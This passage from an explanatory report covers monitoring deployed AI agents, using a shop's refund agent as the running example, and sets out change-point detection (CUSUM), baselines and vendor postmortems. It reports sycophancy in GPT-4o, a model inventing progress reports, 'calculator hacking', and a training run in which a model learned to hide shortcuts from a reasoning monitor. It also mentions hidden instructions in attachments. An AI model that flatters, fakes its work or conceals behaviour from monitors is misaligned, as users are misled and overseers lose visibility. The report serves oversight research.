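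If the shop excludes refunds for which the customer typed the new account number into the chat, and this removes 110 legitimate refunds and no mistakes, the count falls to ten. A tripling of mistakes would then raise it to 14, compared with chance variation of about three. A single ten-day period would still provide only weak evidence, but a persistent rise would eventually be distinguishable from chance.

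### What practitioners find difficult

*Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026), written for the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), collects the problems that practitioners report. It draws on three workshops held in April and May 2025, with about 200 outside experts and staff from more than ten federal agencies, and on a review of 87 papers. It sorts monitoring into six categories.

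| Category | What it checks | Possible measurement at the shop |
|---|---|---|
| Functionality | The system still works as intended | Share of refunds that follow the shop's rules |
| Operational | Service stays consistent across the infrastructure | Failed calls to the payment service |
| Human factors | The system is transparent and useful to people | Time employees spend on each flagged case |
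| Security | The system withstands attacks and misuse | Attachments with invisible text |
| Compliance | The system follows laws and standards | Customer data kept beyond the permitted period |
| Large-scale impacts | Wider effects on people are good | Refusal rates for different groups of customers |

Scenarios A, B and C all belong under functionality or security, so the shop could use the other four categories as a checklist to find risks missing from its list. The NIST report surveys opinions and published observations, and does not measure how well any method works or how common each problem is. Still, four of the problems it lists apply directly to the refund agent.

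The most basic problem is missing ground truth, a reliable record of what the right answer was. Rao and colleagues cite research finding that this information is often late, expensive or unavailable. The shop may not hear about a misdirected refund until the customer complains weeks later, and it may never learn that a refund it granted was undeserved.

Rao and colleagues also list baselines and thresholds as a gap, their term for something that has received too little attention. Workshop participants wanted a defined threshold for how large a deviation should start a review. Data from OpenAI illustrate why such a threshold is hard to choose. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues tracked the rates of 20 kinds of misbehaviour in ChatGPT. The median variation in these rates while one model was in service was larger than the median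 change from one model to the next. Updates to the standing instructions may explain some of this. If a shop's agent were similarly unsteady, a tight threshold could cause frequent alarms, and a loose one could miss a real change.

The shop's agent, payment provider and support desk each number their records differently, so without a shared episode number nobody can connect a complaint to the tool call that caused it. But privacy is a reason to limit such linking, since even timestamps and details of an agent's activity can help identify an unnamed user. The indicator for A needs account numbers, which are among the most sensitive data in the log. The shop could replace each account number with a fixed code, so that analysts can tell whether two accounts match without seeing either number.

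### A risk that launch tests missed

In April 2025 OpenAI released an update that made GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, sycophantic. The model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged impulsive actions. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes how the update passed the company's review.

The update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial alone. One was a new training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. According to OpenAI's early assessment, the changes together weakened the main training signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

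Before the launch, OpenAI ran its usual test datasets, and the results were generally good. Its safety tests focused mostly on harm by malicious users. A small group of users tried the new version and seemed to like it. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but none of the release tests measured sycophancy. OpenAI weighed the testers' unease against the favourable results and launched the update.

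OpenAI began the rollout on Thursday 24 April and finished it the next day. It monitored early use, internal signals and user feedback over the next two days, and by Sunday it was clear that something was wrong. Late that night it changed the model's standing instructions to limit the harm. On Monday it started to restore the previous version, which took about 24 hours. VentureBeat's *OpenAI rolls back ChatGPT's sycophancy and explains what went wrong* (2025) describes widespread reports that the model had supported delusions and destructive ideas. At the time, 500 million people used ChatGPT each week, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

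OpenAI staff had discussed the risk of sycophancy for some time, and the company's Model Spec, which sets out how its models should behave, explicitly discouraged it. But no release test covered sycophancy, and concerns about behaviour did not formally block a launch. An organisation's staff can therefore know about a risk scenario that is missing from the list used to decide what to test.

The trial with users was probably also a weaker check than it seemed, because OpenAI's trials partly measure thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and training had just rewarded the model for good ratings. Ratings could mislead the shop about its refund agent in the same way, because customers also give high ratings for refunds they are not owed.

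After the rollback, OpenAI began adding sycophancy tests to its release process and committed to blocking launches over behaviour problems, even when the only evidence is qualitative. It also acknowledged that people were using ChatGPT for deeply personal advice much more than they had a year earlier. This change in use meant the same flattery could do more harm.

### Searching for risks nobody listed

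OpenAI had hundreds of millions of users, and many of them complained in public. A shop with 1,000 episodes a day cannot count on public complaints, so it has to search its own records.

One method groups episodes by content. A model writes a short description of each episode without names or account numbers, such as "customer asks for refund as a gift card, agent agrees". Software converts each description into a list of numbers, called an embedding, so that similar descriptions get similar numbers. It then groups descriptions with similar embeddings, and a model names each group. An analyst compares group sizes with last month's and examines the groups that are new or growing. For example, if 40 episodes a week suddenly involve gift cards, which the scenario list does not mention, someone should read them.

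Anthropic's Clio was an early tool for this sort of overview. Rao and colleagues quote its developers on its limits, including that it cannot establish what a user intended and that it gives up detail to protect privacy. Grouping is also poor at finding rare harms. The shop expects a hidden instruction to succeed once in 20,000 episodes, so these cases would never form a group of their own.

Another method uses customers' reactions to decide which episodes a model should read closely. In *Discovering unknown AI misalignments in real-world usage* (Sheahan, 2026), reasoning models searched past ChatGPT conversations for signs that the user's mood had worsened, without a list of failures to look for. They then judged whether ChatGPT had done something to cause it, quoted the evidence and grouped the problems by theme. In one case, ChatGPT had promised to work in the background, which it could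 not do, and had invented progress reports. In another, a user asked for a spreadsheet macro to delete some data but did not specify whether to delete entire rows. Without suggesting a backup, ChatGPT wrote code that deleted entire rows. The mistake, a small version of scenario C, became apparent only when the user ran the code and complained.

Conversations in which the mood worsened were about twice as likely to violate the Model Spec. That makes them a good place to start looking for violations, but most violations could still be in other conversations. For example, if the mood worsened in 1,000 of 10,000 conversations, and 4% of those contained a violation compared with 2% of the rest, reviewing only the 1,000 would find at most 40 violations and miss at least 180. A refund agent would be harder to check this way, because customers have no reason to be annoyed when they receive money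 they are not owed.

The choice of model also matters. Measured against human experts' labels, GPT-5 detected problems better than OpenAI's older o3, and o3 did better than o1. A strong model is expensive to run on every episode. OpenAI's *Alignment Research Blog* describes a method, LASER, that combines simple classifiers with reasoning models to select the data most worth evaluating.

The shop can search for anomalies with less work. It would describe each episode by a few numbers, such as tool calls made and order records opened, and have an employee read the 20 episodes furthest from the baseline each day. An episode in which the agent opened 300 order records for one claim would stand out, even if nobody had imagined that harm. The search could miss a steady harm, because after a few weeks it becomes part of the baseline. The shop also has to decide in advance who acts on an anomaly.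 A participant in the NIST workshops reported that it was unclear what the plan was once somebody found an anomaly.

Customer complaints can reveal harms that are not in any log, but they are a biased sample. Another workshop participant expected people to ignore automatic surveys unless they were unhappy. Rao and colleagues also cite research suggesting that people may not report a problem if doing so is burdensome or they don't know they can.

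### Tests built from real use

The searches above find harm after it has happened, but a developer can also use the same records to predict how a changed model will behave before releasing it. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) describes a form of replay called Deployment Simulation. The developer takes a random sample of recent conversations, cuts each one off after a user's message and has the new model write the next reply. Automated auditors search the replies for new kinds of misbehaviour and count the known kinds. The counts serve as a forecast, which the developer checks after the release by repeating the count on real traffic. Because the inputs are realistic, the model gets fewer clues that it is being tested.

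Williams and colleagues tried this on about 1.3 million conversations with GPT-5-series models from August 2025 to March 2026. The clearest success was with an unlisted risk that GPT-5.1 had introduced, "calculator hacking", in which the model used its web browser as a calculator while behaving as if it had searched. A simulation run afterwards showed that the audit would have revealed this before release. The researchers treat the result as limited evidence that the audit would catch other such problems, because calculator hacking was fairly common and was the only significant new misalignment they knew of in that traffic.

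The researchers were much less successful at forecasting how often calculator hacking would occur. For GPT-5.4, they predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, but the actual rate was 35.2, about 21 times the prediction. They attribute most of their largest errors to differences between the simulated environment and the real one. The median error across all predictions was a factor of 1.5.

The method worked best where behaviour changed. Among misbehaviours whose rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5, the simulation predicted the direction correctly in 12 of 13 comparable cases. Tests built from prompts that had caused trouble before predicted it correctly in seven. But for GPT-5.4, the simulation was only slightly better than assuming that nothing had changed since the previous model. It gave the better forecast for 11 of the 20 kinds of misbehaviour, and for eight of the 11 kinds whose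 rate had changed by a factor of at least 1.5. If the shop's new model behaves much like the old one, a simulation may therefore add little to the figures the shop already has.

An agent is harder to simulate than a chatbot because an untested version must not send real payments. Williams and colleagues had another model imitate the tools in about 120,000 programming episodes from OpenAI's own staff, then asked a checking model to tell real episodes from simulated ones. At first, the checking model mistook the simulated version for the real one only 11.6% of the time. This rose to 49.5%, close to chance, once the imitating model could consult the original episode, the code as it was at the time, earlier tool responses and read-only network services.

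A new shop has no traffic to sample. Williams and colleagues tested a substitute, 100,000 conversations from WildChat, a public collection from 2023 and 2024. Estimates based on it were off by an average factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 for recent private data. That is accurate enough to give a rough idea of a chatbot's behaviour, but WildChat contains no refund claims or payment orders.

OpenAI does not expect the method to measure behaviours that occur less than once in 200,000 messages. The shop would be limited to more common behaviours, because its ninety days of logs contain only 90,000 episodes. In those, it would expect 18 cases of scenario A, four or five of B and about one of C.

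### When an indicator loses its meaning

Once people act on an indicator, it can stop tracking what they care about. This is Goodhart's law, which participants in the NIST workshops named as a major challenge. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) gives a measured example, which Cheng (2026) highlighted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* on the forum LessWrong.

During training, models sometimes take shortcuts that earn a good score without doing the task as intended. In one small training run at Google, a penalty for shortcuts was accidentally applied to the model's written reasoning as well. By the end of the run, features of the solutions that are associated with shortcuts had become 26% more frequent. Words related to shortcuts had become 61% less frequent, so anyone who relied on counting them would have concluded that the problem was shrinking. The share of shortcuts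 the model took without mentioning them, which a monitor that read only the reasoning would have missed, had risen from 11.2% to 36.4%.

In a comparable run in which the penalty did not depend on the reasoning, mentions of shortcuts stayed roughly constant. This supports the explanation that the penalty taught the model to stop mentioning them. The run was not part of any production model's training, so the percentages may not apply to released models. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) gives the finding as an example of why Google does not penalise what a model writes in its reasoning.

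The shop does not train its model, but it could weaken an indicator in a similar way. If an employee keeps rewriting the prompt until alerts about suspicious reasoning stop, the agent may only have stopped writing the words that triggered them. To guard against this, the shop can also track an indicator based on actions, such as payments to unknown accounts. If the alerts become rarer but those payments do not, the improvement is probably not real.

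### Harms outside the log

Monitoring can find only what the designers thought to record, which is a serious objection to relying on it. Participants in the NIST workshops also named the streetlight effect, the tendency to search where data are easy to get. Williams and colleagues excluded conversations with file attachments from their ChatGPT simulations for technical reasons. If the shop did the same, it would remove every case of scenario B, and hidden instructions would wrongly seem not to be a problem.

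The objection is weaker against a broad log than against a short list of indicators. People can search old records for things they weren't looking for at the time, and OpenAI's audit could find calculator hacking in conversations that nobody had collected for that purpose. However, wide recording reduces privacy, and even a complete log of the agent's work may omit the people it harms. In one of Sheahan's cases, ChatGPT rewrote a message asking somebody for a gift card, a common pattern in romance scams. The person who might have lost money was not in the conversation, and the method found it only because the user seemed distressed, which Sheahan calls fortunate.

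The shop can reduce this blind spot by collecting some evidence independently of its indicators. It could phone a few customers each week, compare the bank statement with the payment log, and read some episodes chosen at random. If an employee reads 20 random episodes a day for ten days, the chance of seeing at least one example of a harm that affects one episode in 100 is 87%. For a harm that affects one in 10,000, the chance is 2%. Random reading is therefore a reasonable way to find common harms that nobody listed, provided the employee recognises them. A rare harm that leaves no trace in the log would stay under "other" on the scenario list, and the shop would have no indicator to detect an increase in its frequency.

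## How long a change goes unnoticed

Even a harm with a good indicator can continue for weeks before anyone responds. Suppose the refund agent starts breaking the shop's rules three times as often as before. The total loss depends on how many episodes pass before somebody stops it. Better software and quicker staff can shorten part of that delay, but another part exists because violations are rare, and no method of analysing the same data can remove it.

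### From the first violation to the repair

The whole delay has four parts, which an organisation can measure separately.

| Part | What has to happen | Example at the shop |
|---|---|---|
| Onset to first visible sign | The change leaves a trace that the shop could record | A customer notices after ten days that a refund has not arrived |
| Sign to alarm | Enough traces build up to stand out from chance | The number of missing refunds crosses a threshold |
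| Alarm to judgement | A person decides whether the change is real and what caused it | An employee reads the cases after the weekend |
| Judgement to action | Someone stops the harm | Engineers restore the previous prompt |

Detection latency covers the first two parts. If complaints take ten days to arrive, the evidence takes five more to cross the threshold, the judgement takes three and the repair takes two, the harm lasts 20 days. At two extra violations a day, that makes 40 extra violations. A perfect detection algorithm would prevent only the ten that occur during the five days when evidence builds up. The shop would gain more from a leading indicator, such as payment orders to unfamiliar accounts, because it removes the wait for complaints.

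Measured latency also depends on the starting point chosen. *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts* (2026) reports an experiment in which a small model answered a stream of questions that became harder from step 200. The model's error rate passed the permitted level at step 280, and the alarm came at about step 500. The latency was therefore about 300 steps from the start of the change, or about 220 from when the error rate passed the permitted level. The method, which was built for cases with few human labels, raised the alarm about 30 steps earlier than the alternative in the same test.

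### How weak evidence adds up

Suppose the agent normally breaks a rule in 0.1% of episodes, about once a day. An alarm at every violation would go off daily, so the shop needs a way to tell when violations have become more frequent. Statisticians call this change-point detection. It began in factory quality control in the 1920s, and *Sequential change-point detection* (Wang and Xie, 2022) reviews the main methods. The best known is CUSUM (cumulative sum), which E. S. Page proposed in 1954.

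CUSUM keeps a running score S, which starts at zero and changes after every episode t:

Sₜ = max(0, Sₜ₋₁ + log(f₁(xₜ) / f₀(xₜ)))

Here xₜ is the observation, either "violation" or "no violation". The functions f₀ and f₁ give its probability at the old and new rates, and the logarithm is natural. The alarm goes off when the score exceeds a threshold h.

To detect a rise in the violation rate from 0.1% to 0.3%, the shop adds log 3, or about 1.1, to the score for each violation, because a violation is three times as likely under the new rate. An episode without a violation is slightly less likely under the new rate and subtracts about 0.002, so about 550 clean episodes cancel one violation. At the old rate, about 1,000 clean episodes separate two violations and the score keeps falling back to zero, but at the new rate only about 330 do, so the score climbs. The score can't fall below zero, so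 new violations don't first have to offset a year of good behaviour.

*Risk-adjusted observed minus expected cumulative sum (RA O-E CUSUM) chart* describes how hospitals use the same yes-or-no version to monitor surgeons. A second score, running in the opposite direction, can detect improvement, so the shop could use one to notice when a risk scenario has become less likely.

Raising h makes false alarms rarer but real alarms later. Two standard results describe the trade-off:

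average interval between false alarms ≥ eʰ

average delay ≈ h / D(f₁‖f₀)

The first result holds because, while the old rate applies, the expected value of e raised to the score stays the same from one episode to the next. The chance that the score climbs from zero to h before falling back is therefore at most e⁻ʰ, so it takes at least eʰ such attempts on average before one reaches h by chance.

In the second result, D is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, the average amount that each episode adds to the score after the change. For the refund agent it is:

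D = 0.003 × log(0.003 / 0.001) + 0.997 × log(0.997 / 0.999) ≈ 0.0013

Each refund claim gives the shop very little evidence. *Quickest Detection of Hallucination Onset* (2026) estimates that each token (a word or part of a word) supplies about 3.5 units of evidence on whether a model has started to make things up, which is about 2,700 times as much as the shop gets from a whole refund claim.

### Delays for the refund agent

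Suppose the shop will accept one false alarm per million episodes, or about one every 1,000 days. Setting eʰ to one million gives h = 13.8, and dividing by D gives a detection delay of about 10,600 episodes, or 11 days. In that time, the agent would commit about 32 violations, 21 more than at the old rate.

This threshold is much stricter than the shop needs. The bound eʰ allows for any episode to start a climb towards the threshold, but only a violation can, and at the old rate just one episode in 1,000 contains one. Wang and Xie also give a fuller formula, which puts the true interval between false alarms at about 1,600 times eʰ here. The shop can therefore lower h to about 6.45 and still have only one false alarm per million episodes. The delay falls to about 4,500 episodes, with nine extra violations. The table compares the two thresholds in four situations.

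| Situation | Delay with the simple threshold (h = 13.8) | Delay with a calibrated threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Rise to 0.3%, perfect check of every episode | 10,600 episodes (11 days) | 4,500 episodes (4.5 days) |
| Rise to 0.3%, perfect check of a random 10% | 106,000 episodes (106 days) | 45,000 episodes (45 days) |
| Rise to 0.3%, imperfect monitor on every episode | 124,000 episodes (four months) | 33,000 episodes (one month) |
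| Rise to 1%, perfect check of every episode | 980 episodes (one day) | 570 episodes (just over half a day) |

The calibrated figures allow one false alarm per million checked episodes. They come from approximations, so they are accurate to within a few per cent at best. Wang and Xie cite a 1986 proof by Moustakides that CUSUM is exactly optimal under these conditions, meaning that no other procedure with the same limit on false alarms has a shorter worst-case delay. To shorten that delay, the shop would need more evidence per episode or would have to accept more false alarms.

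Accepting ten times as many false alarms shortens detection by less than two days in the first row of the table, because the threshold grows only with the logarithm of the false-alarm interval. The size of the change matters far more. A rise to 0.2% would take about 12,000 episodes to detect, nearly three times as many as a rise to 0.3%, while a rise to 1% would be detected within a day. Small changes are therefore the most likely to go unnoticed, and they do little harm per day but may continue for a long time.

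The scenarios on the shop's list are rarer than the rule violations in this example. If scenario A tripled from two to six misdirected refunds per 10,000 episodes, and the shop learned of each one immediately, the alarm would still take about 16,000 episodes, or 16 days, to go off. In that time the agent would send six or seven extra refunds to the wrong account, costing about $3,300. Any wait for customers to complain would add to the delay.

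### The cost of imperfect checking

In the second row of the table, employees check 100 random episodes a day. They collect evidence a tenth as fast, so the delay is ten times as long. False alarms are also ten times rarer, about one in 27 years, which is needlessly cautious. Lowering the threshold to allow one false alarm per 1,000 days again would cut the delay from 45 days to about 28.

The monitor in the third row reads every episode, catches 80% of violations and wrongly flags 1% of clean episodes. Because clean episodes outnumber violations by about 1,000 to one, it raises about ten false flags a day and less than one correct flag. When violations triple, its total rises only from 10.8 to 12.4 flags a day.

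False flags cause almost all of the added delay. A monitor that missed the same fifth of violations but never flagged a clean episode would need about 5,400 episodes to detect the change, instead of 33,000. The shop can get close to this by having an employee read the 11 or so flagged episodes each day and feeding only the confirmed violations into CUSUM. This would take perhaps an hour a day and shorten the delay by nearly four weeks, if the employee's judgement is reliable.

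Real monitors can be much worse than the one in the example. *SafetyDrift* (2026) tested a language model as a judge of whether an agent's run would end in a safety violation. The judge caught 52.6% of the violations and wrongly flagged 38.2% of the safe runs. When it was shown three steps of context, it caught 57.9% of the violations but wrongly flagged 47.1% of the safe runs. The test was small, with a margin of error of about 15 percentage points, and its safe runs may have looked more suspicious than ordinary refund claims.

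With the first pair of error rates, the shop's alarm would take about 700,000 episodes to go off, not much less than the million episodes between false alarms, so it would give the shop almost no information. *SafetyDrift*'s own method, which estimates the risk of a later violation from the agent's progress so far, caught over 90% of violations with fewer than 15% false flags. At exactly 90% and 15%, the delay would be about six months, so a monitor that helps stop individual runs can still be of little use for detecting that a rare problem has tripled.

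Reserving good judgement for suspicious cases limits its cost. *Real-Time Detection and Repair of LLM Agent Failures* (2026) applies CUSUM within an agent's run to measures of how surprising its behaviour is compared with healthy runs, and calls a language model as judge only when a case needs escalation. The method needs no examples of failure, which suits an organisation that has seen few, but it does need enough runs known to be healthy.

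### What the formulas assume

The delays above hold only if the shop knows both rates exactly, episodes are independent, and the change is abrupt. None of these is quite true of a refund agent.

The shop has to estimate the normal rate from its baseline. Four weeks contain about 28 violations, and chance typically moves that number by about five either way. If the shop recorded 20, it would put the normal rate at 0.07% and get false alarms much more often than it intended. Heidema, Stoepker and colleagues measured this problem in simulations in *The Poisson CUSUM Chart for Monitoring Small Counts* (2026). When they estimated the normal rate from a limited baseline and ignored the uncertainty in that estimate, false alarms came more often than intended in 40% to 60% of cases. With an average of 0.1 events per period, the interval between false alarms varied by 44% from one baseline to another,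 even with 1,000 periods of baseline data.

When events are rare, the baseline may also contain none, as could easily happen with the deleted records in scenario C. A chart built on a normal rate of zero would sound the alarm at the first deletion. The shop may want that for a $20,000 loss, but the alarm would not show whether deletions had become more frequent. Heidema and colleagues developed a method that accounts exactly for the uncertainty in the baseline, and tested it on past reports of chikungunya, a mosquito-borne disease, among travellers. It detected nine major outbreaks with one false alarm. Accounting for the uncertainty raises the threshold, so changes take longer to detect.

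The new rate is even harder to know, because the shop can only guess how bad a future fault will be. A score tuned to 0.3% tends to climb only if the real rate is above about 0.18%, so if violations rose by half, to 0.15%, it would trigger an alarm only by chance. Wang and Xie describe two remedies. The shop can run several scores in parallel, each tuned to a different rise, or estimate the new rate from recent data while the score runs.

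When the monitored data is text rather than counts, even the behaviour before a change is hard to describe with a probability distribution. *Learning to Detect Shifts in Unstructured Data Streams via Monitoring-by-Betting* (2026) therefore considers the classic thresholds impractical for the inputs and outputs of generative AI. Its method instead places imaginary bets on how the data may have shifted and learns from past observations which bets to make.

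Violations are not independent whenever one cause produces several of them. A fraudster who submits ten doctored receipts in an afternoon adds 11 to the score and sets off the alarm, though the agent has not changed. Violations can also be linked when an agent has a memory, since one bad lesson can affect many later claims. Xie (2026), in *Sequential Statistical Inference for Large Language Models*, argues that monitoring should treat a deployed system as a series of connected interactions and look for changes in how each one follows from the last. The paper proposes a research programme, not a tested tool. As a simple first step, the shop could count at most one violation per customer per day.

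Finally, a change may be gradual, like the decline in safety of the models that retrained themselves. While the rate is still rising, each episode adds less to the score than the formula assumes, so the alarm comes later.

### Fixed and moving baselines

When change is gradual, it is harder to decide what the shop should compare new behaviour with. A fixed baseline, such as the four weeks after the assessment, becomes outdated as the business changes. A moving baseline, such as the most recent four weeks, adjusts to changes in the business but also to any slow deterioration, which may then go unnoticed.

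*Control Charts for Multi-Agent Systems* (Helm, Priebe and Duderstadt, 2026) demonstrates both failures in a simulation. Five agents asked each other questions and stored the answers. Ten of the 50 questions had answers that changed over time, so a working agent had to keep learning. The researchers reduced the group's behaviour at each step to a single number and raised an alarm when it moved too far from the baseline average.

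With a fixed baseline, the agents' learning repeatedly set off false alarms. A moving baseline of 200 steps mostly avoided these. The researchers then made one agent start giving false answers. The moving baseline caught a quick switch, but during a slow one the alarm limits moved along with the group's behaviour, and the change went largely undetected. The slow switch made the other agents' accuracy decline steadily and settle at a lower level.

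Once a lasting change is older than the window, the baseline consists entirely of changed behaviour, so the chance of an alarm returns to the ordinary false-alarm rate. Helm and colleagues note that CUSUM has the same weakness if it keeps recalculating its baseline from recent data. They conjecture, but have not proved, that no monitor can both ignore legitimate learning and detect every hostile change. Their proof for moving baselines assumes that normal behaviour stays statistically constant, which was not true even in their own simulation. The simulated agents were also far simpler than a working refund agent.

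The shop could have this problem even without a hostile agent. If violations grew by 5% a week, they would triple in about 23 weeks. Comparing each four weeks with the previous four would show a rise of only about 22%, from 28 violations to 34, which is close to normal random variation. With a four-week moving baseline, the imperfect monitor in the table could miss even an abrupt change, because it needs about 33 days to raise the alarm and the baseline would absorb the change after 28.

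A reasonable compromise is to keep both a moving baseline, which catches sudden faults without constant false alarms, and a frozen copy from the last assessment, which shows how much the agent has changed since. The frozen baseline will often raise an alarm for harmless reasons, such as a new product range, so a person has to decide each time whether to accept the new level. With a moving baseline alone, the shop would accept every slow change without anyone deciding to.

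### Tests of detectors on language models

How well CUSUM can work is limited by the quantity it monitors. Şenol (2026), in *The Silent Cost of Conversation History in LLM Reasoning*, tested whether signs that are available without knowing the right answer can warn of falling accuracy. Three models had 100-turn conversations in which they had to keep track of quantities such as a budget or the stock in several warehouses. Accuracy fell from about 60% in the first five turns to about 10% after turn 20, even in conversations where the questions never became harder.

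The obvious warning signs barely changed. For GPT-4o-mini, the similarity score for its repeated replies rose from 0.94 to 0.98, and a score for whether its reasoning contradicted itself fell only from 0.54 to 0.47. A model that has the wrong stock figure in its history can reason from it consistently, so its replies look as orderly as before. The decline also began at the first turn, so there was no healthy period to use as a baseline.

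Şenol then replaced the history with a correct summary of the current state, which removed the collapse, and made the questions harder at set points. The detectors still did badly, and none met the study's criteria of early warnings, few false alarms and success across models. When rules developed on GPT-4o-mini were applied to two other models, CUSUM on accuracy caught the planned change within 33 turns in six of 18 conversations for one model and one of 18 for the other. A rule based on self-contradiction signalled in 11 and 16 of the 18, but also in six and three of the 12 conversations where nothing had changed.

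Some of this failure comes from having too few turns to average. If accuracy starts at 80% and is averaged over 20 turns, a single conversation can reliably reveal only a drop of about 24 percentage points or more. Pooling six conversations lowers this threshold to 10 points, and pooling 18 lowers it to five. When Şenol pooled six conversations, CUSUM on accuracy detected every type of planned change in both models, but it also gave a false alarm in one of the four pooled streams with no change. The shop should therefore combine evidence from many customers. However, pooling would not help with the warning signs that did not change, and the experiment used older models on tasks with exact numerical answers.

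An organisation can put the same test questions to the agent at intervals instead of waiting for real episodes. Kaplan (2026) measured how small a change such a test can detect in *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*. He gave two small open models three sets of prompts: 30 questions, each in six wordings, about whether they would seek more power or resources than a task needs; 30 questions about whether they would accept being stopped or modified; and 35 harmful requests. He then created changes of known strength by training copies of the models on medical advice and varying how much of it was subtly harmful.

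The smallest change the test could reliably detect depended on how the model behaved to begin with. On the questions about power and resources, it was about three percentage points for a model that reasoned before answering and gave the desired answer 95% of the time. Where answers varied more, the change had to be 6.5 to 11 points, and for the harmful requests, 11 to 23. Because most of the uncertainty comes from the model's own variability, halving the smallest detectable change takes four times as many questions, and a better judge would hardly help.

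If a refund agent breaks a rule once in 1,000 episodes, that rate is far below this resolution. Kaplan calculates that distinguishing a rate of 0.4% from one of 0.9% takes about 4,000 independent replies from each version of a model. By the same arithmetic, the shop would need about 7,800 test claims per version to distinguish 0.1% from 0.3%. It could run them overnight on simulated tools, which would be faster than waiting for real violations. A weekly set of 50 test claims would reveal only a very large change.

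Kaplan found that a setting can hide a change completely. A model trained on advice that was three-quarters harmful answered no differently from a copy trained on correct advice, as long as it reasoned first. With reasoning switched off, the same model gave the desired answer 30 percentage points less often. If the shop tests its agent with full reasoning and later switches reasoning off to save money, a change that had been there for months could suddenly appear. The change would then have begun long before it was visible in any log of live episodes. Kaplan produced the change deliberately in small models, so it is unclear how often ordinary updates have this effect.

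### Faults that developers found late

Published accounts of faults show which parts of the delay are longest in practice. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (September 2025) covers three bugs that made Claude's answers worse. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* (April 2026) covers three changes to its programming agent and related products.

| Fault | Start | Discovery | Repair | Days from start to repair |
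|---|---|---|---|---|
| Some requests went to servers set up for much longer texts | 5 August 2025 | Users complained from early August; Anthropic opened an investigation in late August | 4 September | 30 |
| Servers produced stray characters, such as Thai in English answers | 25 August 2025 | By 2 September | 2 September | 8 |
| A compiler bug made the model choose wrong words | 25–26 August 2025 | First in Haiku 3.5, later in Opus 3 through user reports | 4 and 12 September | 9 to 18 |
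| The agent reasoned less by default | 4 March 2026 | Users complained soon afterwards | 7 April | 34 |
| The agent kept losing its earlier reasoning | 26 March 2026 | Anthropic needed over a week to find the cause | 10 April | 15 |
| An instruction to be brief made its code worse | 16 April 2026 | A broader set of tests revealed a 3% drop | 20 April | 4 |

The repair dates are when Anthropic first deployed a fix or reversed the change. The routing fix finished rolling out to Anthropic's own platforms and Google Cloud on 16 September. Anthropic closed the incident in its public log, *Model output quality* (2025), the next day, 43 days after the first bug appeared.

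In the routing case, the bug initially affected 0.8% of requests to one model, and Anthropic could not distinguish the early complaints from normal variation in user feedback. On 29 August, a routine change in how Anthropic distributed traffic made the problem much worse. At the peak two days later, 16% of requests to that model went to the wrong servers. Complaints jumped, but Anthropic did not immediately connect them with the traffic change. Its tests had missed the problem, partly because Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes, and its privacy rules limited engineers' access to the relevant conversations.

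The longest delay in the table, 34 days, had a different cause. Anthropic spent most of that time evaluating a change it had made on purpose, so a faster alarm would have saved little time. In March 2026 it lowered the default reasoning effort because users had complained about long waits, and its own tests showed only slightly weaker results. Soon afterwards, users began to report that the agent seemed less intelligent. Anthropic first tried to make the setting easier to find, and restored the higher default only after most users stayed on the lower one and more complaints arrived.

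The bug that erased the agent's reasoning would have been hard to find with any general test. It affected only sessions that had been idle for over an hour, and an unrelated change hid it in most sessions that staff used for testing. But users' own records contained evidence of it. InfoQ (2026) reports that Stella Laurenzo analysed 6,852 Claude Code session files, with 234,760 tool calls, and found that the agent had become more likely to edit straight away instead of researching first. Anthropic's account does not confirm everything in her analysis, but the symptoms match closely. A customer that logs tool calls can therefore detect some of its supplier's faults.

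After the 2025 bugs, Anthropic promised more sensitive tests and continuous quality checks on its live systems. In 2026, neither its tests nor its staff's own use initially reproduced the problems users were reporting. The faults were of different kinds in the two years, so this does not prove that the new checks failed, but Anthropic still depended on complaints. The table probably also understates typical delays, because it includes only faults that somebody found and that Anthropic chose to publish. ChatGPT's sycophantic update became apparent within days, but ChatGPT had hundreds of millions of users, and many of them noticed the change.

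In both years, several faults overlapped and each affected a different part of the traffic, so their combined effect looked like random variation. The same could happen with the refund agent. Suppose a tenth of its episodes use a new payment service, and violations in those episodes rise from 0.1% to 1%. The rate across all episodes rises only to 0.19%, and a single CUSUM score would take about 14 days to raise the alarm. A separate score for the new service would take about 570 of that service's episodes, or six days. If the rise affected all episodes equally, ten separate scores would each use only a tenth of the evidence and would usually be slower than one. The shop could run both kinds, with roughly twice as many false alarms, but only if its log records which service, model version and prompt each episode used.

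## When risk scenarios go out of date

Even a fast alarm detects only the harms the shop has chosen to count. If the scenario list no longer fits the agent, the shop may detect a rise in misdirected refunds within days but get no warning of a different harm that now costs more.

### What scenario drift means

Scenario drift here means the growing mismatch between the scenario list and the agent's real behaviour and use. The term does not appear to have a settled meaning in research on agents, although Lu and colleagues' periodic review of scenarios addresses the same problem. Rath's "agent drift" refers only to changes in the agent's behaviour, whatever the scenario list contains.

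The mismatch counts as drift only if it grows over time. If the shop overlooked a harm on the first day, the list had a gap from the start, and a better analysis might have closed it. Drift affects a list that was adequate when the shop wrote it. A list can have both problems. OpenAI's missing test for sycophancy was a gap, and drift made it more dangerous as more people asked ChatGPT for personal advice.

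Engineers usually use "data drift" to mean a change in the mix of inputs, P(x), and "concept drift" to mean a change in the right answer y to a given input x, P(y | x).

| Change | Example at the shop | Effect on the scenario list |
|---|---|---|
| Data drift | More customers attach a photograph of the receipt | Scenario B may become more likely, because more claims have attachments |
| Concept drift | The shop extends its return period from 30 days to 60, so a claim on day 45 is now valid | None for A, B or C, but a scenario about undeserved refunds would need new wording |
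| Change in the agent | A new model stops asking customers to confirm their account | Scenario A becomes more likely |
| Change in the monitor | A new version of the judging model flags twice as many clean episodes | None, although an indicator rises |

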